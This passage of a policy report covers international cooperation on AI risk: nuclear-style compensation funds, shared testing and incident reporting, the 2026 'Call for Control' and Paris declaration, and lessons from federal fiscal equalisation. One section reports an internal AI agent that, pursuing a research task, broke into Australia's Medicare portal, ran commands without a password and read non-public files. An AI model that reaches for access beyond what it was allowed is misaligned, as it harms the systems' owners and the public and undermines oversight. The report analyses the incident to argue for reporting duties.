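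The Centre for Disaster Protection finds that the countries most at risk have far less disaster finance arranged in advance, and several large donors cut their budgets sharply in early 2025. If donors paid the premiums in an AI pool, poor members could lose their cover for reasons unrelated to AI, unless the donors committed money for several years.

### Nuclear accidents and payment by capacity

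The Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) requires the countries with the most nuclear power to pay most of the cost. States adopted it in 1997, and it came into force in 2015, according to the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment*. Its twelve members include the United States, Japan, India and, since January 2026, Britain.

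Under the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)*, if a reactor accident harms people, the country where it happened must first make available at least 300 million SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account (about £320 million). If that isn't enough, the other members contribute to a shared fund. Each member owes 300 SDR for every megawatt of heat its reactors can produce, so a large reactor of 3,000 megawatts adds 900,000 SDR. These contributions supply about 90% of the fund, and the rest depends on members' shares of the United Nations budget. Half the fund is normally reserved for damage outside the country where the accident happened.

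The fund contains no money until there is an accident, and even then it is small. Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expected it to raise about £120 million per accident, including £6.6 million from Britain (*Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 2025). Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has cost tens of billions of pounds.

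Countries without reactors also had to contribute to the fund set up by the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, unless their share of the UN budget was at the minimum. Ghana says such costs are why only three African countries have joined (Ghana Embassy in Vienna's *Ghana signs amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*). In January 2026 the members agreed to end these payments, though all of them must ratify the change. The fund would lose only about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). Similarly, charging countries that build no frontier AI would raise little for an AI fund and might keep them out.

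### Could compute take the place of reactors?

Suppose all countries joined an AI fund meant to raise $10 billion after a disaster, with 90% of the money divided by countries' shares of compute and 10% by their shares of the UN budget. With about 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the world, the compute charge would be about $530 per H100-equivalent, less than 2% of the cost of a chip and its share of servers and networking. The United States has about 72% of the compute and pays 22% of the UN budget, so it would owe $6.7 billion.

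The United States would probably object. The nuclear convention addresses this situation by capping a country's share at its UN percentage plus eight percentage points, unless the accident happened in its territory. The same cap would reduce the American contribution to $3 billion and the whole fund to $6.3 billion.

Compute is also harder to count than reactors, because companies can smuggle chips or rent them to customers abroad, while a reactor stays in one place for decades. Charging countries for the chips located in them would make Germany pay for American-owned chips there, so charging the owner's home country would be fairer.

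A more basic problem is that compute doesn't measure danger very well. A country would contribute as much to the fund for a cluster that recommends videos as for one of the same size that trains a frontier model. A small open-weight model could also do a lot of damage on machines that the fund never counted. Reactor capacity is an imperfect measure too, because a country contributes no more for a badly run reactor than for a well-run one. Compute would still be a reasonable guide to who can afford to pay and who profits, but the fund would need another way to reward caution.

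The United States did join the nuclear convention, which lets victims claim only from the reactor's operator, in the courts of the country where the accident happened. Companies that supply parts therefore don't face lawsuits elsewhere. American AI developers might welcome similar protection, and that could persuade Washington to contribute.

But it is much harder to say who "operates" an AI system. Tran gives the example of a South-East Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company may be too small to compensate the victims. The American developer could pay, but it doesn't control how others use the model. A rule that protected the developer completely would leave many victims unable to sue anyone who could pay.

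### Proposals for compensating AI victims

No intergovernmental fund for AI losses appears to exist. Tran's survey, from January 2026, discusses what such a fund could borrow from other fields but doesn't propose a specific institution. Most existing proposals are national. For example, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes the legal scholar Tracy Pearl's plan for an American fund for people hurt or killed in self-driving car crashes. A tax on sales of the cars would pay for it. Victims could choose between full compensation from the fund and going to court, and participating manufacturers would have to share data and help improve the cars' design.

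Under no-fault compensation, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. This suits AI, since an ordinary person can rarely show why a model made a mistake. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes paid people injured by vaccines on this basis, including in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. A similar scheme for AI could help people in poor countries who have little chance of suing a company in California. But countries would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, whereas a vaccine scheme covers medical injuries to people who had a particular injection.

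European nuclear treaties divide the cost of an accident into layers. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* requires the operator's insurance to pay the first €700 million. The country with the reactor pays the next €500 million, and all the members jointly pay another €300 million. AI developers could similarly pay first, through compulsory insurance. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist, called for nuclear-style insurance for AI companies in November 2025. Layers would keep small claims from reaching the shared fund, but Tran points out that high minimum amounts could exclude countries with little capital or few insurers.

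### Keeping developers responsible

Tran objects to public cover mainly because developers would keep their profits while taxpayers paid for their accidents. She thinks governments have a better case for paying when they helped create the risk, for example by deploying the system themselves. Much of the benefit of commercial AI goes to its owners and customers, whereas vaccines protect people who never bought them.

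Public cover can also make accidents more likely. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 3 and cuts the chance of a loss of 100 from 10% to 5%. It saves 5 on average, so a developer that had to pay the whole loss would buy it. If a public fund paid everything above 50, the developer would save only 2.5 on average and would not buy it.

The fund could correct this by charging the developer for its half of the cover. A fair charge would be 5 without the safeguard and 2.5 with it. The safeguard would then save the developer 2.5 on its own losses and 2.5 on the charge, which together exceed the safeguard's cost. The fund would need to check that the safeguard exists and works as the developer claims. It should also be able to pay victims immediately and then recover the money from any negligent developer.

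No charge can make a company pay more than it is worth, so the public would still bear the remainder of the very largest losses. That is a reason to restrict the most dangerous systems instead of relying on insurance.

Countries without frontier developers can tax the AI services that American companies sell to them, even if they can't make those companies join their fund. If the members together spent $50 billion a year on AI services, a 1% levy would raise $500 million. Customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices, and the US government might retaliate if it saw the levy as a tax on American companies. The members could defend the levy more easily if they charged their own developers the same rate.

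## How can countries share the work of preventing AI harm?

Insurance fails when one faulty model hurts every insured country at once, but prevention works better in that case because a single repair protects everyone who uses the model. Suppose ten countries rely on the same model, which has a 10% chance each year of a failure that costs each of them 100. A joint testing programme that costs 30 a year would halve that chance. It would save each country 5 a year on average, which is too little for any of them to fund it alone, but the ten together would save 50. If they split the bill equally, each would pay 3 and come out 2 ahead. If three of them paid nothing, the other seven would each pay about 4.3 and still come out ahead.

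Prevention is also the only protection against harms that no fund could compensate afterwards, such as a complete loss of human control over AI.

### What can a small state do alone?

Preventing AI harm involves at least five tasks. Testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, ideally before a model's release. Incident reports warn others when something has gone wrong. Common standards specify what to test and what to report, so that results from different countries can be compared. Verification means checking that developers and governments follow the rules they have accepted, for example that a company ran the tests it describes. Emergency response limits the damage once a system is causing harm.

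The table shows how far a small state could get with each task by itself. The entries are judgements.

| Task | What a small state can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Try out models that anyone can buy or download | Early access to closed models, and often specialists and chips |
| Incident reporting | Watch its own networks | Reports from developers, and warnings from countries hit earlier |
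| Common standards | Copy a standard that others have written | Enough partners that developers will follow the standard |
| Verification | Inspect systems on its own soil | Entry to laboratories and data centres abroad, mainly in the United States and China |
| Emergency response | Disconnect its own services and restore them from backups | Someone with the power to shut the model down |

Money helps with some of this work. Singapore, for example, could hire excellent testers, but they couldn't examine an unreleased American model without the developer's permission. Verification is the hardest task for a small state because almost everything it would need to inspect is in another country.

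### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and its statistics portal gives researchers aggregated figures on health spending. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions without a password, read some non-public files and created a small test file on the server.

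| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and alerts the national cyber security centre | 88 |
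| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, presumably because it was still 18 June in America when the agent broke in, at about 4 or 5 a.m. Australian time.)

An OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare web portal did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay in finding and reporting the breach is more worrying. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a review the company began partly because of a separate break-in at Hugging Face in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's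 Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Australia, and emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for a day and a half.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. But Australia's government had also missed the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will look into why.

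### What a shared reporting duty would have changed

If OpenAI had been required to notify the affected country within 72 hours of discovering a breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. If every country also had a contact point staffed around the clock, ministers could have known that same day, about five weeks earlier than they did.

Developers would need a duty to check regularly what their agents have done, because a deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the incident. If OpenAI had found the breach within a week, Australia could have known by the end of June, and the company would have had a warning about its agents before the break-in at Hugging Face. But routine checks might not have caught the breach, because there are so many runs to search.

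Australia could impose such a duty by itself, and its government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. But if countries shared the duty, a report from one would warn the others. A health ministry with similar software could have checked its own portal in August. The affected country should get the details first, and the others should get them after it has fixed the flaw, because an earlier description could help attackers. A shared duty would also help countries with less influence than Australia. Albanese could take his complaint directly to OpenAI's chief executive, but the leader of a small, poor country might not get the same attention.

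### The Call for Control

On 21 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, joined other leaders in asking for shared reporting of serious AI incidents. The request is part of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched at the United Nations in New York. Albanese's office had known about the breach for about two days by then, and Australians learned of it three days later.

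The official text, Office of the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
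- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

The leaders want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI." This matters because a safety standard is of little use to a poor country that can't tell whether a model meets it. But the leaders don't say in the text who would pay for the expertise they ask for.

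On 21 September the official text had 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not signatories at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

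The organisers held an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries took part, though this does not mean that all of those countries signed. Romania, which had not been among the first signatories, sent its foreign minister and offered to share its expertise. Experts from interested countries will study how to make AI use safer and discuss possible international mechanisms, Cotidianul reports.

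Støre has compared the proposed institution to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). So far the resemblance is slight, because the Call creates no agency, defines no capability thresholds and binds nobody. Its request for testing before deployment might not have covered the Medicare agent, because OpenAI was using it internally. A testing rule would need to apply before a company gives an agent internet access, even for research.

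### The Paris declaration

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security followed on 9 November, initiated by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Unlike the Call, it has company signatories. The official text, Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies that signed that day. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some news reports give other numbers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries and ten companies.

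Five of the nine governments had also signed the Call in September. Australia and Germany had signed it but are not on the Paris list. BetaKit notes that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris either.

The signatories made firmer promises on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | What they accepted | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework, a shared public repository, and publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format | A commitment without a deadline |
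| Shutdown | Developers will be able to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use | A commitment without a deadline |
| Independent testing | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Leaves developers a lot of discretion |
| Incident reporting | They see value in common categories and timely warnings, and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Mostly an intention to keep talking |
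| Damage across borders | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible | No promise to pass such a law |

The shutdown commitment could have applied to the Medicare agent, because it covers internal use, but OpenAI would first have had to notice what the agent was doing. The wording on incident reporting is much weaker. Even if OpenAI had signed the declaration in May, it could have taken a month to inform Australia without clearly breaking a promise.

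The declaration is non-binding. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but the commitment adds little in a country without such standards. The French presidency's announcement also gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

### Help for countries that can't test

Countries without AI testers can learn from countries that have them. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories say the network can help make test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Their planned repository could include testing tools and the results of stress tests. A regulator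 in Sierra Leone might then be able to look up how a chatbot performed in tests before letting hospitals use it.

Countries that already have some expertise have begun to cooperate more closely. On 12 November Britain and Norway announced plans for their AI institutes to share good testing practices and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also offered his institute's expertise more widely.

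But published results cover only what the testers chose to test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in English may be easier to trick in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, and foreign institutes are unlikely to test an old tax portal in Freetown. The most urgent findings, such as a new way to break into power grids, will probably be too sensitive to publish. A country with no testers would therefore also need a confidential channel for warnings and a right to request tests, and the declaration provides neither.

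Another order like the one on Fable 5 could also stop British or Japanese testers from using an American model, unless the US government made an exception for them.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also help by giving every government the same account of the evidence. It released its first brief on 21 September, the day of the Call. The brief covered AI safety and risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). A foreign ministry with no AI specialists could use the brief to check what a company or a powerful ally tells it.

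However, the panel may find it hard to stay current because developers haven't published everything they know about their models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). That would help, but a country can't learn from a report on the evidence whether the model it plans to buy next month is safe.

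### Can the others start without the United States and China?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content of the Paris declaration. But he told Global News that it will fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before." The absence of the two leading countries, the United States and China, weakens the declaration further, because promises between signatories such as Norway and Bahrain do nothing to slow a dangerous training run in either country.

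Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more hopeful. It acknowledges that the Call is only a call to action, but describes it as a possible sign that middle powers are creating the tools and networks they need to coordinate on AI safety. Countries could later put voluntary standards into law. Britain is already considering legislation that would make companies report serious AI incidents. If its partners adopted the same definitions and deadlines, a developer could send one report instead of thirty, and would have less reason to resist the requirement.

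A group also has more bargaining power. Suppose a reporting duty would cost a developer 1% of its profits, and that a country provides 0.5% of those profits. If that country threatens to close its market, the developer will lose less by leaving than by complying. Twenty such countries together provide 10%, so the developer will comply if it believes their threat. They could also require reports about internal systems, like the Medicare agent, as a condition for selling public systems. But the threat is believable only if the countries are willing to go without some of the best models, and the US government might retaliate on the developer's behalf.

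This approach is most likely to work for incident reporting, which is a small burden on developers and doesn't require anyone to enter their laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted the general idea. The approach is much less likely to work for verification, because developers and their governments will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors examine training runs, and a 10% share of the profits may not be enough to persuade them. Foreign customers have even less influence if a company is building a dangerous system for its own use or for its country's military.

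Middle powers can reasonably start with reporting and shared tests, but they can't verify what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories until those governments agree to it. Britain plans to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027, which will give it a chance to raise verification with the United States and China, since both are members.

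## What do federations show about sharing money and risk among unequal members?

Joining a federation is a much larger commitment than sharing test results or incident reports, which a country can stop doing whenever it likes. Members hand some of their taxes and decisions to a common government, and the richer ones often pay for the poorer ones year after year. Federations such as Canada have lasted for more than a century on these terms, longer than any AI institution has existed.

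### Why states federate

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation is a bargain between politicians. Some want to control more territory but can't or won't conquer it. The others give up some independence because they fear a foreign threat or want a share in some opportunity abroad. In 1787, for example, the American states had reason to fear Britain and Spain. Riker's theory doesn't explain every case, since Belgium became federal by decentralizing an existing unitary state.

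The order on Fable 5 was a kind of foreign threat, but it lasted less than three weeks. If Riker was right, middle powers won't give up much control to an AI pool until they fear a more lasting threat. The United States has even less reason to give up control, unless it comes to fear losing to China.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of countries as a trade-off between the savings from being large and the disagreements that come with a more varied population. If a joint AI laboratory cost $12 billion a year, three members would pay $4 billion each. Doubling the membership to six would save each original member $2 billion, but doubling it again to twelve would save only another $1 billion. Newcomers may also want different things, such as military research or a ban on it, so compromise would become harder as the savings shrank.

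Alesina and Spolaore also argue that free trade makes small countries more viable, because their companies can sell to the whole world without belonging to a large state. Similarly, a country that can reliably buy AI from abroad has less to gain from a pool.

Another economist, Wallace Oates, argued in 1972 that members of a federation should decide for themselves unless joint provision is cheaper or one member's choice affects the others. The table applies this test to AI, and its entries are judgements.

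| Task | Does one member's choice affect the others? | Is it cheaper to do jointly? | Who should do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Yes, one discovery can protect everyone | Much cheaper | The pool |
| Training a general-purpose model | Only a little | Much cheaper | The pool, for members that want one |
| Defending government networks | Partly, since attackers reuse what works | Somewhat cheaper | The pool for warnings, members for repairs |
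| Adapting AI for schools and hospitals | Hardly | Hardly, since languages and curricula differ | Members |
| Retraining workers who lose their jobs | Hardly, unless members share the cost of unemployment | Hardly | Members, perhaps with common money |

### Insurance and redistribution

Federations move money between members for insurance and for redistribution, which are easy to confuse. Insurance helps whichever member has had a bad year, so over time each member can expect to get back roughly what it pays in. Redistribution helps members that are consistently poorer, and the richer ones don't get their money back.

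Suppose that each year one of two countries, A and B, earns 100 and the other earns 60. A is the higher earner 70% of the time, so it averages 88 and B averages 72. If they split their combined income of 160 equally, each gets a steady 80, which costs A an average of 8 a year. Under the square-root rule from the earlier prize example, removing the risk is worth only about 1 a year to A, so it would refuse. It would also refuse to share a smaller part of the difference, because that would still cost it more than the added security is worth.

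If B also pays A a fixed premium of 8 a year, A gets 88 every year and B gets 72. These are their averages without the risk, and both are about 1 better off than they would be alone. This arrangement is pure insurance and meets the participation constraint, but the poorer country pays the richer one every year, which B's government might find hard to explain to its voters.

### When insured governments take less care

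Moral hazard can arise between governments too. *Federal Fiscal Constitutions* (Persson and Tabellini, 1992) analyses this problem using a model of two identical countries whose good and bad years are independent of each other. Each government can spend money to make good years more likely, for example by retraining workers. A common scheme then transfers money from the country with the higher income to the other. The people running the scheme can see each government's total spending on employment policy, but not how much goes to useful retraining rather than income support.

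Suppose two countries each face a 20% chance every year of a wave of AI job losses that would cost 100. Retraining costs 12 a year and cuts the chance to 5%. A country on its own would pay for retraining, because it reduces the average loss by 15. But if the two countries split all their losses equally, half of that saving goes to the other country. Retraining then saves the country that pays for it only 7.5, so neither country does it. Each loses an average of 20 a year, when both could have retrained and brought the total down to 17, with 12 spent on retraining and 5 in losses.

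Sharing less of the loss solves the problem. If transfers close only 40% of the gap between the two countries, each bears 80% of its own losses. Retraining then saves a country 12, just enough to cover the cost. Persson and Tabellini reach the same general conclusion, that partial insurance is the best the countries can do when nobody can check their efforts.

The countries have to fix the level of insurance before they pay for retraining, and then keep to it. Once both have paid, each would prefer to share all the remaining risk. But if governments expect that renegotiation, they won't retrain anyone. Persson and Tabellini suggest that a federation can keep its promise more easily if it pays unemployed people directly. Changing such a programme takes legislation, and people with safe jobs will oppose making it more generous.

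The common fund can also pay for prevention it can verify. If the two countries split the bill for both retraining programmes, a country deciding whether to retrain its workers faces a cost of 6 and a saving of 7.5, even with full insurance. In Persson and Tabellini's model, splitting the bill helps as long as a dollar spent through the common fund does more than half as much good as a dollar spent locally. Oates's test can therefore mislead a federation that applies it to one task at a time, because retraining looks like a local matter until members start insuring one another against unemployment.

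These results are for similar countries, and Persson and Tabellini warn that they may not hold for very different ones.

### Who decides how much to share?

In a second *Federal Fiscal Constitutions* paper, Persson and Tabellini (1996) set aside moral hazard and look at unequal regions. As with A and B above, one region has good years more often than the other, and their good and bad years cancel out. Inside each region, most people have fairly safe jobs, and a minority bears most of the unemployment risk.

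If regions can use a fixed premium, they all agree on full insurance and argue only about the size of the premium. But equalisation formulas usually have no premium, so any extra insurance also redistributes money. The amount of insurance then depends on the procedure the regions use to decide.

If the two governments bargain, the luckier region would fare better than the other without a deal, so it can hold out for less sharing. The regions end up with too little insurance, and the more unequal they are, the less they share.

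If the whole federation votes on a common unemployment benefit, voters choose too much insurance. People with risky jobs in the lucky region side with most of the unlucky region's voters, because both groups expect to gain. This coalition gets stronger as the regions become more unequal, although the proof covers only fairly similar regions. If each region can afterwards reject the deal in a referendum, voters will choose a benefit just low enough for the lucky region to accept.

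International agreements on AI are bargains between governments, so the model predicts that they will share too little, especially when the members are very unequal. A worldwide vote on payments between governments would not help, because everyone in a region would vote the same way and the more populous side would win. Only payments to individuals create alliances across borders, and no AI pool is close to having a common welfare system.

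The model leaves out migration between regions and private insurance, both of which matter a great deal in real federations.

### How much risk do real federations share?

When a US state has a worse year than the rest of the country, its residents don't bear the whole loss. *Channels of Interstate Risk Sharing* (Asdrubali, Sorensen and Yosha, 1996) estimated how such losses were absorbed between 1963 and 1990. If a state's output fell by $100 relative to other states, capital markets absorbed $39, for example because shareholders elsewhere owned part of the state's companies. The federal government absorbed $13 through taxes, benefits and grants. Saving and borrowing absorbed another $23, and consumption fell by the remaining $25.

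*Risk Sharing across U.S. States and EU Countries* (Gervais and Hosseini, 2022, revised March 2026) applies the same method to newer data and to all 27 EU members. *Interstate Risk Sharing in Germany 1970-2006* (Hepp and von Hagen) does something similar for German states.

| Members and period | Capital markets | Government | Saving and borrowing | Not absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states, 1963–1990 | 39% | 13% | 23% | 25% |
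| US states, 1985–2022 | 59% | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| US states, 2010–2019 | 42% | 7% | 36% | 15% |
| EU countries, 2010–2019 | 3% | −1% | 37% | 61% |
| West German states, 1970 to unification | 19% | 50% | 17% | About 14% |

EU households were therefore about four times as exposed to a local shock as American ones. Figures for the euro area alone are harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *Do fiscal transfers or markets contribute more to stabilization?* (2015) quotes a Financial Times summary of IMF research, in which euro-area countries smoothed 40% of shocks and regions of the United States and Germany smoothed 80%. Government transfers accounted for only 15% in the United States and 10% in Germany. The German figure is far below Hepp and von Hagen's 50%, perhaps because the IMF research covers a different period. Hepp and von Hagen find that the balance between the channels changed after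 unification.

Gervais and Hosseini estimate that differences in company ownership explain about three-quarters of the gap between the United States and the EU. When an American state's output falls, profits fall by more than wages, and shareholders all over the country bear the loss. This accounts for an estimated 85 to 93% of what capital markets absorb. About 45% of the effect fades within a few years as wages adjust. European companies' profits also fall in bad years, but their shareholders mostly live in the same country as the company.

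Owning shares in AI companies might protect countries against AI job losses better than a modest system of transfers, because the shares would probably rise in value as AI displaced workers. But this only helps countries that can afford the shares, and Europe is moving away from shared ownership in general. According to the ECB (2026), cross-border lending in the euro area has grown since late 2022, but stock markets have become less integrated. Loans insure countries less well than shares do, because a borrower still owes the money after a bad year.

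Governments still matter despite these estimates. Markets work across American states partly because the states share laws, courts and a currency. The estimates also measure only how members cope with year-to-year changes, and lasting redistribution can be far larger. Persson and Tabellini cite studies of Italy and Germany around 1990, in which government policies gave the poorest regions money worth more than 60% of their GDP and cost the richest regions over 5% of theirs.

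### An equalisation formula

Fiscal equalisation is the main tool for this kind of lasting redistribution between governments. It narrows the differences in how much revenue members can raise. Suppose a federation has three members. Rich has 20 million people and raises $200 per person, Middling has 30 million and raises $100, and Poor has 50 million and raises $40. Together they raise $9,000 million from 100 million people, or $90 per person.

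Full equalisation leaves every member with $90 per person. Rich pays $110 for each of its 20 million people, or $2,200 million. Middling pays $10 for each of its 30 million, or $300 million. Poor receives the total of $2,500 million, or $50 for each of its 50 million people.

Now suppose Rich raises another $1,000 million, perhaps by attracting AI companies and taxing them. The average rises from $90 to $100 per person, so Rich, with 20 million people, ends up with $2,000 million instead of $1,800 million. It keeps $200 million of the extra $1,000 million, or 20%, which matches its share of the population. Middling would likewise keep 30% of any extra revenue it raised, and Poor would keep 50%.

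Partial equalisation closes a fraction *e* of each member's gap to the average, so a member with a share *s* of the population keeps 1 − *e* + *es* of any extra revenue.

| Share of the gap closed | Revenue per person afterwards (Rich, Middling, Poor) | Share of extra revenue kept (Rich, Middling, Poor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200, $100, $40 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Half | $145, $95, $65 | 60%, 65%, 75% |
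| Four-fifths | $112, $92, $80 | 36%, 44%, 60% |
| All | $90, $90, $90 | 20%, 30%, 50% |

Small members have the least incentive to collect tax, which would be a serious problem in a worldwide scheme. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so under full equalisation it would keep only 4 cents of each extra dollar of AI tax revenue and have little reason to collect it. If the scheme closed only a tenth of the revenue gap between members, the United States would keep just over 90 cents.

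A formula can also compare how much members could raise at a standard tax rate, whatever rates they actually charge. A member then keeps all the extra revenue if it raises its rate, and bears the whole loss if it cuts its rate to attract companies. It still shares the gains with other members when its economy grows. The standard rate would matter for AI because countries might otherwise offer developers tax holidays and leave the other members to make up the lost revenue.

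### Canada, Germany and the European Union

In Canada, the federal government pays for equalisation out of its own taxes. It compares what each province could raise at average tax rates and tops up the poorer provinces to about the average for all ten, within limits on total payments. No province sends money to another, but people in rich provinces bear more of the cost because they pay more federal tax. In 2021, about 62% of voters in oil-rich Alberta supported removing the commitment to equalisation from Canada's constitution. Alberta couldn't change the constitution by itself, and the payments continued.

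German states share more directly. Since 2020, Germany has divided the states' portion of value-added tax to close 63% of the gap between each state's financial capacity and the average. The federal government then gives the weakest states 80% of what they still need to reach 99.75% of the average. A state that starts at 80% of the average rises to 92.6% after the first step and to about 98.3% after the second.

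This brings German states very close together, but it weakens their incentives. By the arithmetic in the example, a poor state with 5% of the population would keep only about 12 cents of an extra euro, ignoring some complications in how Germany counts revenue. Bavaria, the largest payer, challenged the system in the Constitutional Court in 2023.

The European Union has no such formula. Its members pay into a common budget worth about 1% of their combined income, mostly in proportion to the size of their economies. About a third of the budget goes to cohesion policy, which funds projects such as roads and training, mainly in poorer regions. These payments can be large for a poor member, but they still leave its government's revenue far below the average.

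| | Canada | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the money come from? | Federal taxes | Shared value-added tax and federal taxes | Mostly members' contributions |
| How far does it go? | Poorer provinces reach roughly the average | The weakest states reach nearly the average | It funds projects without equalising revenue |
| Who decides? | The federal parliament | The federal parliament and the state governments' chamber | All member governments together, with the European Parliament's consent |

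The EU went further in July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when its leaders agreed to jointly borrow up to €750 billion (in 2018 prices) and pass the money to members as grants and loans. Most of it went through the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which *Lessons Learned from the Recovery and Resilience Facility* (Pekanov, 2025) calls an unprecedented step in Europe's monetary union. Members will repay the grants through the EU budget by 2058, so larger economies will pay more regardless of how much they received.

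The pandemic hit every member at once, so the kind of risk sharing the ECB (2022) describes, which covers shocks to single countries, wouldn't have worked. Borrowing helped because it spread the cost over decades. A group of countries could borrow in the same way after an AI failure that struck every member, but only if lenders believed the members would still be able and willing to repay.

The programme was also less like insurance than its purpose suggests. The EU allocated 70% of the facility's grants according to population, income per person and unemployment before the pandemic. Only the other 30% took account of how much each economy had shrunk. Much of the programme therefore redistributed money to poorer members and those with long-standing unemployment. Richer members probably accepted this more easily in an emergency than they would have in a normal year.

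Next Generation EU was also slow. Governments and parliaments had to approve the borrowing, and the first payments from its recovery facility arrived in August 2021, more than a year after the agreement. *Assessing Next Generation EU* (Codogno and van den Noord, 2020) argues that a permanent common fund would respond faster and more automatically, and warns that the EU may struggle to show the same solidarity next time. But a permanent fund would be more exposed to moral hazard, because governments could count on it in advance.

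### The double-majority vote

The EU makes many of its laws by a double majority. A proposal from the Commission needs the support of at least 55% of member states, or 15 out of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's people. Neither a few large countries nor many small ones can therefore pass a law without the others. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four countries, so the three largest can't do it by themselves.

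Neither test protects rich members from poor ones. If the three-member federation above used the same percentages, any decision would need the support of at least two members with at least 65% of the people. Middling and Poor have 80%, so they could make Rich pay more, while Rich and Middling have only 50% and couldn't pass anything without Poor.

The EU requires unanimity for its long-term budget and for the rules on what members pay in, so no country can be outvoted on either. Its 2020 borrowing also needed unanimous approval and ratification in every member state. An AI pool could likewise let each member approve its own maximum contribution, while using a double majority, of countries and of population, for matters such as testing standards. Population shares would give the United States very little protection in a worldwide pool, so it would probably also demand a veto or votes tied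 to investment.

### What can states copy without a federation?

Members of a federation share at least four things that countries in general do not, one of which is common taxation. Canada's federal government collects taxes before it pays the provinces, so Alberta can't hold back its share. An international pool usually depends on each government agreeing to pay, and a government can refuse just when the others need the money.

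Federations also have courts that their members normally obey. Bavaria can sue over equalisation, but it keeps paying while the court decides. No court can make a country keep paying into an AI pool.

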